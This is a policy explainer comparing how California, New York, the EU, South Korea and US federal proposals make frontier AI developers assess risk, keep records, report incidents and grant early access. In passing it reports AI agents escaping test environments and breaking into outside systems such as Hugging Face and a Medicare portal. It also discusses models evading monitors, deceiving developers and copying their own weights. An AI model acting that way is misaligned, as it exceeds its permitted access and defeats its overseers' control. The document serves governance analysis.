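At the end of the assessment, someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A weak duty lets the developer simply state that it is, while a demanding one requires a safety case, which includes an argument for that conclusion and not just a list of test results.

A list for the model in the earlier example might record that it failed in all 30 attempted break-ins, that monitors caught 95% of planted attacks, and that the company logs all use. The reader has to work out what these facts together show about the risk. A safety case would start from a claim, such as that the model will not steal its own weights if employees use it to write code. It would divide this into smaller claims: the model lacks the skill, it shows no inclination, and monitors would stop an attempt in time. Under each it would give the evidence and the reason for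 believing it. The 30 failures would appear under skill, and the developer would have to explain why the simulated network resembled its own, why the elicitation was good enough, and why the model had probably not recognised the test. A critic can attack any of those explanations but could easily miss the same gaps in a bare list.

Delaney and colleagues ask developers to present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions, state how uncertain they are, and explain any evidence they leave out. They do not expect a formal proof. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5, it skipped some tests for sabotage and explained that the model's limited ability to act on its own made them unnecessary. Without that explanation, a reader could not have known whether METR had judged the tests irrelevant or forgotten them.

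Under the guide, using a model internally should add no meaningful risk beyond what publicly available AI systems and other tools already create. Many developers now use this idea of "marginal risk", but Ziosi and colleagues explain that the result depends on the baseline, and companies variously compare a new model with human performance, their own previous model or a competitor's. If each of three successive models adds 10% to the risk of the one before, each increase looks small, but the total risk rises by about a third. Risk could build up across the industry in the same way.

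A demanding duty would require developers to measure a model's risk against a fixed baseline. OpenAI does this by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021, so the baseline does not rise with each new release. But this comparison may overstate the effect of one company's decision to release a model if a competitor already offers the same help. The assessment could report comparisons with both the 2021 tools and those available now, but the law would have to specify which one decides whether the model is acceptable.

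### A named person and an internal audit

Some frameworks don't name a responsible person. ARI proposes that each developer name an officer responsible for maintaining the framework and putting it into practice. A stricter law could also require that officer to sign each assessment and penalize them for any statement they knew to be false. This would give the officer a strong reason to ask awkward questions before signing. But the officer would still depend on what the staff report, and the staff may be under pressure to release the model.

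An internal audit function gives the company's board another source of information. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a team that checks a company's governance, risk management and controls, and reports directly to the board rather than to the managers whose work it examines. Listed companies and banks routinely have one. At a frontier developer, auditors could check whether the safety team ran the tests promised in the framework, whether managers saw the results before they approved the release, and whether anyone overrode an objection. The EU's Code of Practice asks its signatories to make the board, or an equivalent body, responsible for this kind of assurance.

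Gomez and colleagues compare audits at three levels. Audits of the model examine its abilities and refusals. They give the most direct evidence of danger, but cost the most, delay releases the most and go out of date the fastest. Audits of the surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring, are cheaper and stay valid for longer. Audits of governance examine who can approve or stop a release. They are the cheapest and stay valid the longest, but cannot show whether a particular model is dangerous.

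These differences affect how often auditors need to return. By the paper's figures, major models appear roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit of a model would soon be out of date because the company would have replaced the model. An annual review of who may approve a release could still be useful eleven months later.

The paper examines possible designs, so it cannot show that internal audit has made any AI developer safer. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence in late 2025 that existing checks covered company-wide governance or whether developers followed their own frameworks. They also acknowledge obstacles, such as the security risk of giving auditors sensitive technical information and the difficulty of staying independent in a company dominated by its founder. One possible arrangement combines a permanent head of audit inside the company with outside specialists. Because the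 auditors still work for the company, this arrangement cannot replace an external audit.

### Triggers and records

A law could require as little as a single assessment before release, but companies alter models, give them new tools and use them for new jobs, and any of these changes can invalidate an earlier conclusion. Delaney and colleagues propose three questions for deciding when a developer must submit a new report on internal use.

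1. Is the system riskier than anything the developer has released to the public? It might be more capable, have fewer safeguards, or reason in a form that humans cannot read.
2. If so, has something undermined the previous safety case, such as a rise in the model's abilities or an unexpected security incident? The developer then has 14 days to submit an update, and a full one if the damage to the old argument is significant.
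3. If not, have three months passed since the last report? The developer then files a routine update, which may repeat much of the old one.

Fixing a bug or adding one tool would not trigger a report by itself. The quarterly deadline exists because many small changes can add up to a much riskier system. ARI proposes a similar arrangement for the automation of AI research, with a confidential filing every quarter and another within four business days of any material change. These deadlines apply only to the paperwork, but a stricter law could also require the company to stop using a model while its safety case is out of date.

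Outsiders can check a company's self-assessment only if the company keeps adequate records. A weak duty requires it to keep its conclusions, while a demanding one requires the prompts, the software around the model, the scoring rules and the logs of every run, including runs the company decided not to count. The IAPS guide puts the full methods in a technical annex so that others can repeat the tests. With the logs of the 30 failed break-ins, an inspector could see within an hour whether a tool had crashed each time, which they could not tell from a summary alone.

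### How much should the law prescribe?

Detailed test protocols would go out of date faster than most rules, because the evaluation of dangerous abilities is, according to Schuett and colleagues, "currently more art than science". A protocol written a few years ago might have tested a model's answers to questions but not what it could do if given a computer and a day to work.

The problem with general duties is that they let each company choose its own safety standard, which ARI argues is the same as having no standard at all. Under its blueprint, the regulator would set minimum standards for every framework and update them on a fixed cycle, using what developers, government scientists and independent researchers have learned. Updates could change the technical requirements but could never reduce the margin of safety.

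The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a law could let developers decide how to test for a dangerous ability and still set a limit on it. The limit would have to be one that the regulator can measure, and the Oxford review suggests that agreed measures tied to actual harm do not yet exist. ARI's promise never to reduce the margin of safety has the same problem, since nobody can reliably measure that margin.

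Some elements of the duty are ready for detailed rules. Schuett and colleagues believe that reporting duties can already be specific, because the information governments need is fairly clear and companies worried about trade secrets have a reason to withhold some of it. The same reasoning applies to the list of risks, the named officer, the triggers and the records. A legislature could write strict rules for all of these now and leave test methods to developers. The acceptable level of risk would still be judged case by case, and whoever judged it would hold most of the power.

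Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, question whether the law should start from models. They propose that the duties apply to a company because of its own characteristics, such as spending more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing. Many of the duties would then concern the company's conduct as a whole. (Ball wrote the paper before joining the White House science office.)

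Like Caputo, they argue in part that thresholds for training computation miss important models. Their example is OpenAI's o1-mini, which almost certainly fell below the usual threshold but did better than many frontier models at mathematics and programming. They also say the computation is hard to count, because a regulator would have to decide whether to include failed training runs, generating artificial training data, and the work of an earlier model that helped to design the new one. States could decide differently, and companies could arrange their training to stay just under the threshold.

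An assessment could also cover risks that are not specific to any single model. A developer has to protect the secrets of its training methods and watch for insiders who sabotage its safety systems. A duty on the company fits these risks better than a duty that begins when a particular model crosses a threshold. It also fits internal audit, which examines how an organisation makes decisions.

A spending threshold would miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply, and it might cover a large company that built nothing dangerous. ARI would combine spending and compute thresholds by covering developers that have begun a training run of at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year, but this would still miss the small company.

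Ball and Ramakrishnan want to keep requirements about models but make them part of a broader set of duties. Someone would still have to test whether a model can break into a network, and would face the same uncertainty after 30 failed attempts.

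## What do enacted laws require developers to assess and file?

Enacted laws require much less than the demanding version of each of these steps. California and New York require large developers to write down how they assess catastrophic risks, follow that document, publish summaries when they release a model, and send the state summaries about internal use. The EU's AI Act also requires developers to reduce the risks, and it lets officials test whether they have done so. South Korea requires developers to send their results to a ministry, but the fines are very small. None of these laws requires a developer to get official approval before releasing a model.

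### Which developers the laws cover

The computation thresholds in California and New York are ten times the EU's, so a company that trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations has to assess the model's risks for the European authorities but not for either state.

The revenue threshold leaves a larger gap. Both states count the revenue of a company and its affiliates in the preceding calendar year, so a new laboratory with billions from investors but little revenue would not be "large", however capable its model. It would have to publish a report when it releases the model, but the report need only give the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on them, none of which concerns catastrophic risk. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents and avoid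 misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but in both states the clauses that set the main civil penalties refer only to large developers.

Companies that build products on someone else's model are mostly outside these laws. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, a business that only uses, licenses or hosts another developer's model is not a frontier developer under New York's law. The rules are less clear for a company that takes a frontier model with freely available weights and trains it further. Both statutes count the original training run together with any later training that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", but do not specify whose original run counts. National Law Review advises companies that fine-tune or materially modify a model to examine their position more closely.

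By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions in the state's law. Only the legislature can change them. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training begins that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify this.

### California's framework and reports

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duty is for a large frontier developer to write a frontier AI framework, publish it, put it into practice and comply with it. The statute, in AGORA's archive, lists ten topics. The framework has to describe how the company:

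- takes account of national and international standards and of industry practice;
- sets capability thresholds and assesses models against them;
- applies mitigations based on those assessments;
- reviews the assessments and mitigations before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- uses third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
- decides when to update the framework, and when a modified model needs a new report;
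- protects unreleased weights from theft and tampering;
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
- makes sure, through its internal governance, that staff carry out these processes;
- manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight.

These topics cover most of the steps in a full assessment, but the company decides what to write under each one. On a literal reading, it could cover the topic of third parties by stating that it hires outside testers whenever its own staff see a need. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee, but the enacted text does not require them.

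When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put these summaries in a system card. They are due by the time of release, so officials may see them at the same time as customers. The Act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, excluding access given mainly for development or evaluation. A developer therefore need not publish the summaries for a model that only its own staff use, or one it has shared with an outside laboratory for testing.

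A summary can leave out a great deal. For the simulated break-ins described earlier, a company might write that the model failed every attempt. SB 53 does not expressly require it to add that there were only 30 attempts, or that the testers used basic tools. The company may also remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. SB 53 does not expressly give any official the right to read that text, although the Attorney General could presumably obtain it in a lawsuit.

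**Internal use.** A large developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It must do this every three months unless it chooses another reasonable schedule and informs the office in writing. The duty applies to assessments the company has made. The Act does not separately require it to assess internal models every quarter, so how often it does so depends on its framework.

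The office must keep these internal-use summaries confidential, and the state's public records law does not apply to them. SB 53 requires the office to review incident reports but doesn't require it to review the summaries. The clause that lets the office pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature or federal agencies doesn't mention the summaries either. An official who noticed a worrying summary could ask the company about it, but the Act doesn't give the office power to make the company stop using the model.

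### A standard the company can change

In the earlier example, the biological threshold is a 25% gain on a laboratory task, and a test shows a gain of 40%. Suppose the company's framework also promises not to release a model above the threshold until a special filter is working, which will take another three months.

If the company releases the model anyway, it has broken its own framework, and California's Attorney General can sue. The company could instead raise the threshold to 50% and then release the model. SB 53 requires it to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Nobody has to approve the new figure, and the Act does not define an adequate justification. Since the 30 days run from the change, the public might not learn about the new threshold until after the release.

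The text does not prohibit a change made only to escape a bad result, although a court could take a stricter view. If the company releases the model and raises the threshold a week later, however, the amendment does not undo the earlier breach.

Disclosure provides most of the restraint on a company that might move its threshold just after a model crosses it. The company must still summarise the test and its result in the release report, and readers can compare the old framework with the new one. It will therefore have to explain the change to customers, journalists and legislators. That may deter a company that values its reputation for caution, but it will do less to deter one that is falling behind its competitors.

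The duty to comply also gives companies a reason to make vaguer promises. If a company's framework commits it to at least 300 attempts at each dangerous task, using a version of the model that does not refuse, the Attorney General can prove a breach by counting the attempts in the logs. If the company promises only "appropriate testing", proving a breach requires a dispute between experts. Companies may still write precise frameworks to reassure customers or because European regulators expect them, but SB 53 penalizes vague wording only if it amounts to a failure to describe the topic at all.

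SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers are also prohibited from making such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. The Act exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. If a company ran 30 weak tests and announced that its model "cannot" break into a network, it would have claimed more than it knew. The legal dispute would be about whether the claim was reasonable at the time, which is hard to settle while experts disagree about how much testing is enough.

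Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. That maximum is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and far less for the leading developers. The Act does not specify when a single failure counts as several violations. If a company skipped the same promised test on five models, the Attorney General could argue for five penalties, but even $5 million might be less than the cost of delaying a release.

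California's law is therefore fairly good at making companies disclose their standards and penalizing those that don't follow their current version, but it does much less to control how strict those standards are.

### New York's final text

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stronger than the final law. It would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Mondaq reports that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated an amendment with lawmakers, signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The amendment, published as New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original article with one close to California's text. The final text omits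 the prohibition, which a court could have used to decide that a risk was too high even if the company's own framework allowed it.

From 1 January 2027, large frontier developers in New York must write, publish and follow a framework on the same ten topics as in California. They must publish the same summaries at release, may make the same redactions, and have the same 30 days to publish a changed framework. The Act applies to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, even if its headquarters are elsewhere. Accredited universities doing academic research are exempt.

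California requires a framework to describe how the company "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each one. A statement that the company hires outside testers when needed might satisfy California's law but would be hard to defend under New York's. Large developers will probably write one framework for both states, so New York's standard would in practice apply to both.

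**Registration.** A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement with DIGIT and paid its share of the office's running costs. National Law Review reports that the Department of Financial Services has told companies to register by 1 January 2027. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, contacts and main owners. A private company must name everyone who holds a stake of at least 5% or has held one in the past five years, while a listed company names only owners of 50% or more. The company must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if it transfers ownership of the model or the information changes materially.

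Registration resembles a licence, but the statute gives DIGIT no grounds for refusing a company that files a complete and truthful statement and pays. The statement does not describe what the model can do. After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day that a company fails to file or to correct false information, and can collect any unpaid share of the costs. A year without registration would cost $365,000 plus that share. The Paypers reports that a state spokesperson declined to explain how New York would enforce registration.

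New York also requires summaries of internal-use assessments every three months. A company can follow another schedule only if DIGIT agrees, whereas in California the company can set the schedule itself. According to National Law Review, the department's guidance requires each summary within 30 days of the end of the calendar quarter, so the deadlines are 30 April, 30 July, 30 October and 30 January.

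A summary on that schedule can arrive after the public release. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally from late February 2026 and announced it in early April. Had New York's rule applied, the summary for that quarter would have been due on 30 April, about three weeks after the announcement. These filings can show officials how a company manages internal risks over time, but their timing makes them a poor way to warn officials about a particular model.

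New York's office can share the summaries more easily than California's can. The Act allows DIGIT to pass them to other government bodies and requires it to consider sending them to the Attorney General, who can sue. The Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026.

DIGIT can also make rules to carry out the Act, which lets it consider further reporting or publication requirements. The Act's examples include requiring companies to send DIGIT their frameworks, which they otherwise only have to publish. The Paypers reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review the frameworks.

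DIGIT could use this power to close some of the gaps in the summaries. For instance, it could try to require companies to report how many attempts they made in each test, how they elicited the model's abilities, and whether the model seemed to recognise the test. It would probably find it harder to justify a rule setting a maximum acceptable risk, because the power covers reporting, publication and carrying out the Act, which contains no such maximum.

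The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in California, these penalties cover missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and failure to follow the framework, and individuals cannot sue under the Act.

### Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day as New York's law. The Paypers describes SB 315's requirements as similar to California's, which require large developers to maintain and publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. Illinois also requires independent audits of safety compliance.

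### The European Union's two layers

The EU's AI Act is binding, and a voluntary code explains how to comply with it. Article 55 of the Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations falls into this category, though the developer can try to persuade the Commission otherwise. The developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it using standardised, state-of-the-art methods and attack it to find weaknesses. The developer must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

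The main legal difference between the European and American laws is that European law requires developers to mitigate systemic risks. A developer in California breaks the law if it publishes no framework or ignores the one it has. In Europe, a developer can follow its framework fully and still break the law if the framework doesn't adequately mitigate a systemic risk.

Article 55 gives little detail about these duties, so the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice supplies it. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), METR's guide for employees of AI companies, signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The definition in California's SB 53 leaves out manipulation as such and may leave out help for a human hacker, so SB 53 may not require developers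 to test for either, although the Code does.

The Code is also more specific about testing. Evaluators should have enough computing power, staff and engineering support and, where appropriate, a version of the model with minimal safeguards. Kodama and Chen report a recommended minimum of 20 business days' access before release. The Code generally also requires outside evaluators, though not for a new model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

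A large developer in California must also describe how it protects its model weights, and then do what it described. A signatory to the Code must at least aim to stop insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out of the company, and outside attackers who are not working for a state. Anthropic has admitted that its security did not yet protect against sophisticated insiders, so this minimum may be difficult to meet.

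#### The framework and the model report

Under the Code, a developer prepares two main documents. Its Safety and Security Framework describes how the company assesses and reduces risk across all its models, including tiers of risk, the measures each tier requires, and the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. A Model Report applies the framework to one model. It explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable, how large the safety margin is, and what conditions would invalidate that conclusion. It also includes test methods and results, random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and any reports from outside evaluators. A Model Report is much closer to a safety case than the summaries that California requires.

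The AI Act and the Code set these dates for the filings:

1. The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that its model will meet it.
2. It completes its framework within four weeks of that notice, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the EU market. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days of completion.
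3. It gives the AI Office the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. If the office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, provided that the developer sends an interim version without delay.
4. It updates the report when something undermines the conclusions. For its most capable models it does so at least every six months, unless an exception applies, such as an unchanged model.

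The AI Office may therefore see the framework before the release but receive the complete Model Report three weeks after the release. The Code sets no waiting period in which officials must read either document, so it leaves the release decision with the company.

Signatories publish summaries of these documents only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so the European regulator gets far more detail than the public. In California, the public sees the framework and the release summaries, but no official automatically gets the full assessment. The European arrangement is better for expert review of sensitive evidence, as long as the AI Office has enough experts.

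European law is weaker on models that never leave the company than SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which expressly cover internal use. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which Kodama and Chen quote, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Code calls for risk assessment throughout a model's life, but a developer that kept a powerful model for its own research could argue that the Act didn't yet apply.

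#### Signatories and others

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral have signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter. Meta declined to sign. xAI did not sign the Code's other two chapters, on transparency and copyright.

Meta still has to comply with Article 55. A developer that neither follows an approved code nor complies with a European harmonised standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". In its guidelines, the Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing the developer's measures with those in the Code. It also warns that developers outside the Code may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply.

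In practice, the gap analysis makes the Code the standard by which the Commission judges every company, although a company could in principle reach the same level of safety in another way. Signing the Code is a way to show compliance with the Act, but the Commission can still find that a signatory has failed to comply.

#### Powers since August 2026

Developers have had to comply with these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

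The Commission can now demand documents and evaluate, restrict or withdraw models. It can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation, and if the result raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk. These powers let it review a company's judgement about acceptable risk in a way that California's law does not. In the example of the threshold raised from 25% to 50%, the AI Office would receive the amended framework within five business days and could examine whether the new figure left the public adequately protected.

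A developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies if it gives misleading information, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores an order. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million, several hundred times the maximum for a single violation in California. When it sets a fine, the Commission must take into account any commitments the developer made under the Code.

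The AI Office can act on a weak assessment only if it notices it, and its safety unit had only a little over 40 people, so a large maximum fine does not guarantee careful supervision. A developer might reasonably expect officials to examine the most important releases closely and read many other reports briefly. But a company that knows officials might check its full assessment has more reason to do it properly than one that only has to publish a summary.

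### South Korea

Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires developers to manage the risks of certain AI systems and send the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. Operators of these systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The duty applies to systems whose cumulative training computation is above a threshold set by government decree, which is 10^26 operations, and which also meet the decree's further conditions.

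This duty is broader than California's in one respect, because the ministry receives the results directly and not only summaries about internal use. But the Act does not require developers to wait for the minister's reply before releasing a system.

The penalty is also very weak. The minister can investigate a suspected breach and order the company to correct it, and a company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won, about $20,000. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. A frontier developer would care much more about the order and the publicity around it than about the fine.

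### The FRONTIER Act and pre-emption

The United States has no federal statute that requires developers to assess frontier models. The main proposal is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It grew out of their discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that they introduced the bill on 23 July and that it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill would require companies that train frontier models to disclose details of those models, plan how to manage severe risks, report safety incidents to the government and let independent verification organisations review their work.

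The dispute is mainly about pre-emption, the power of a federal law to displace state law. The discussion draft would have blocked state laws on how companies build AI models for three years, or longer if Congress renewed the ban, but states could still have regulated how people use AI. According to Trahan's office, the legislation would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Developers would then have had one set of duties, but the states would have lost the power to impose stricter ones.

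At the start of December 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting that version of the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would displace only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build their successors.

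A federal minimum of this kind would be easy to apply to deadlines. If Congress required incident reports within five days, the federal rule would override California's 15-day rule but not New York's 72-hour rule. Laws that differ in kind are harder to compare. New York requires a more detailed framework than California, and Illinois requires an audit. A federal law that required an audit but a less detailed framework would be stricter than New York's in one respect and weaker in another. Courts would have to decide whether to compare whole statutes or individual duties, unless Congress specified this in the law.

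The bill is unlikely to change anything soon. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then must start again in the next one. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, which may favour Trahan's version. But Lau and colleagues put their majorities at 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, well short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto.

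The state laws remain valid in the meantime. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. It also blocks California's cities and counties from passing their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

### The laws compared

The table lists the main duties that each law places on the developers it covers most fully. It omits Illinois, whose law resembles California's except on audits.

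| Law | Who is covered | What the developer assesses | Who sees it | Approval before release | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with revenue over $500 million | Catastrophic risks from release and internal use, against thresholds the company sets | The public sees the framework and release summaries; the Office of Emergency Services gets internal-use summaries | None | $1 million per violation |
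| **New York, RAISE Act** (from 1 January 2027) | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | The same risks, with a more detailed framework | The public sees the framework and release summaries; DIGIT gets internal-use summaries | None, but the company must register | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones; $1,000 a day for registration failures |
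| **EU, AI Act and Code of Practice** | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Systemic risks; the Code names weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control | The AI Office gets a signatory's full framework and Model Report; the public gets summaries where necessary | None, but the Commission can later restrict or withdraw a model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
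| **South Korea, AI Basic Act** | Operators of systems above 10^26 operations that meet further conditions | Risks throughout the system's life | The Ministry of Science and ICT | None | 30 million won for ignoring a corrective order |

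## What must a developer tell a regulator before being asked?

No enacted frontier AI law makes a developer wait for approval, so officials often learn of a danger in time only if the developer tells them. Apart from its scheduled filings, a developer can report an incident, give notice of a coming model, let government testers use a model before release, or talk regularly with officials about how it complies with the law. These four practices make up proactive engagement, which means telling or showing a regulator something before it asks.

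California and the EU require developers to report incidents, as will New York and Illinois from January 2027, but only events that fit each law's definition. The EU also requires developers to give notice of a coming model. California does not, and New York's registration identifies the company but not its next model. Giving officials early access to models is still voluntary in the United States and Britain. EU officials can now demand access, but developers don't have to offer it before being asked. Compliance talks are also voluntary, although companies that decline them may receive formal questions instead.

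### Incident deadlines

The California Legislature found in *California SB 53* (2025) that officials need timely reports to respond when new capabilities threaten the public. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), a developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

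The report can be short. SB 53 requires the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use. Members of the public can also report confidentially through Cal OES's reporting page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, so the victim of an attack could file a report even if the developer did not. From 2027, Cal OES will publish anonymised totals once a year.

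New York allows 72 hours and is more precise about when they begin. According to National Law Review, the period starts when a developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Suppose that on a Monday a developer's logs show one of its agents causing an incident that meets the definition, and its engineers then spend three weeks confirming the details. The report would probably be due on Thursday in New York, but in California the company could argue that it "discovered" the incident only when the engineers finished. New York's regulator accepts amended reports, so a developer can send what it knows and correct it later. New York also has a 24-hour rule for imminent danger to life, much like California's.

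The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. For signatories, the Code of Practice turns "undue delay" into a number of days from when the company learns that its model was involved:

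- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights.

The Code allows developers more time to report a death than a hack, possibly because it takes longer to establish whether a model contributed to a death, whereas a stolen model or a continuing attack can do more damage every day. The Code also requires updates at least every four weeks until the developer resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. In California and New York, a developer that learns more after its first report may amend it but does not have to.

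### Why California's definition missed the break-ins

During 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models. California's law was in force, but most of these events probably did not count as critical safety incidents. The law defines the term as any of the following:

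1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. a model's use of deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

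A break-in that injures nobody does not meet the law's requirements for stolen weights or loss of control, because both require an injury. An attack by an agent without human oversight can be a catastrophic risk under the law, but only on the scale of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. None of the break-ins is known to have come close to that scale.

The deception clause comes closest to covering these incidents. It might apply to an agent that hid its traffic from the developer's monitors, but an agent that finds and uses an unguarded route to the internet has not necessarily deceived anyone. Even if the agent did deceive someone, the developer could dispute whether the incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer makes that judgement first, and officials may never hear of an incident it decides not to report.

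CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* describes the law as setting a high bar and reports that supporters of stricter regulation want to lower it. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend by 16 November how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including the recent hackings. The order could not change the definition itself.

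There is a good case for a lower reporting threshold. An agent that breaks out without hurting anyone shows officials which controls fail while there is still time to fix them, so a definition that requires injuries excludes some of the most useful reports. But developers run very large numbers of agents, and a duty to report every blocked attempt would overwhelm a small office. One workable threshold might be unauthorised access to any system outside the company, which an engineer can usually establish from logs without estimating the risk of a catastrophe.

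New York's shorter deadline of 72 hours would not solve this problem by itself. The final text of its law follows California's closely, so most of the break-ins would probably not have triggered the deadline either.

### The Medicare case

A deadline that runs from discovery can also allow a long delay between an incident and its notification. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and gave notice on 10 September, between 72 and 101 days after the access.

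Suppose that the access had counted as a reportable incident under all three sets of rules. Notice on 10 September would have met California's deadline only if OpenAI had made its discovery on or after 26 August. It would have missed New York's 72-hour deadline and the Code's five-day deadline for cyberattacks even if the discovery had come on the last day of August, ten days before the notice.

Most of the delay would have remained even with perfect compliance, because OpenAI took between one and three months to learn what its agent had done, and none of these deadlines runs during that time. A law could instead count the deadline from the date of the incident, but it would then penalize companies for failing to report things they did not know. A duty to monitor addresses the problem more directly, because it penalizes companies for failing to check what their agents do.

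### Early access in the United States

Early access lets officials test a model while its developer can still change it. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directs federal agencies to set up a framework for this. According to MeriTalk, a developer may let government testers use a covered model for as long as 30 days before any other trusted partner receives it. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance. A developer can decline, offer a week instead of a month, or release the model before the testers have finished.

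A voluntary scheme can still delay a release. The broadcaster DW reported that OpenAI delayed the launch of GPT-5.6 until July at the US government's request. The order gave the government no licensing power, but a company that wants federal contracts and favourable regulation has other reasons to agree. Officials have less influence over a developer that cares less about its relations with the administration, and that may be the developer that most needs checking.

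The American AI Security Act would make the review compulsory. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and code-breaking, access to a covered model before first releasing it and again before releasing a substantially modified version. They would also have to hand over information about its training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations cannot replace this review because they lack the capacity and security clearances.

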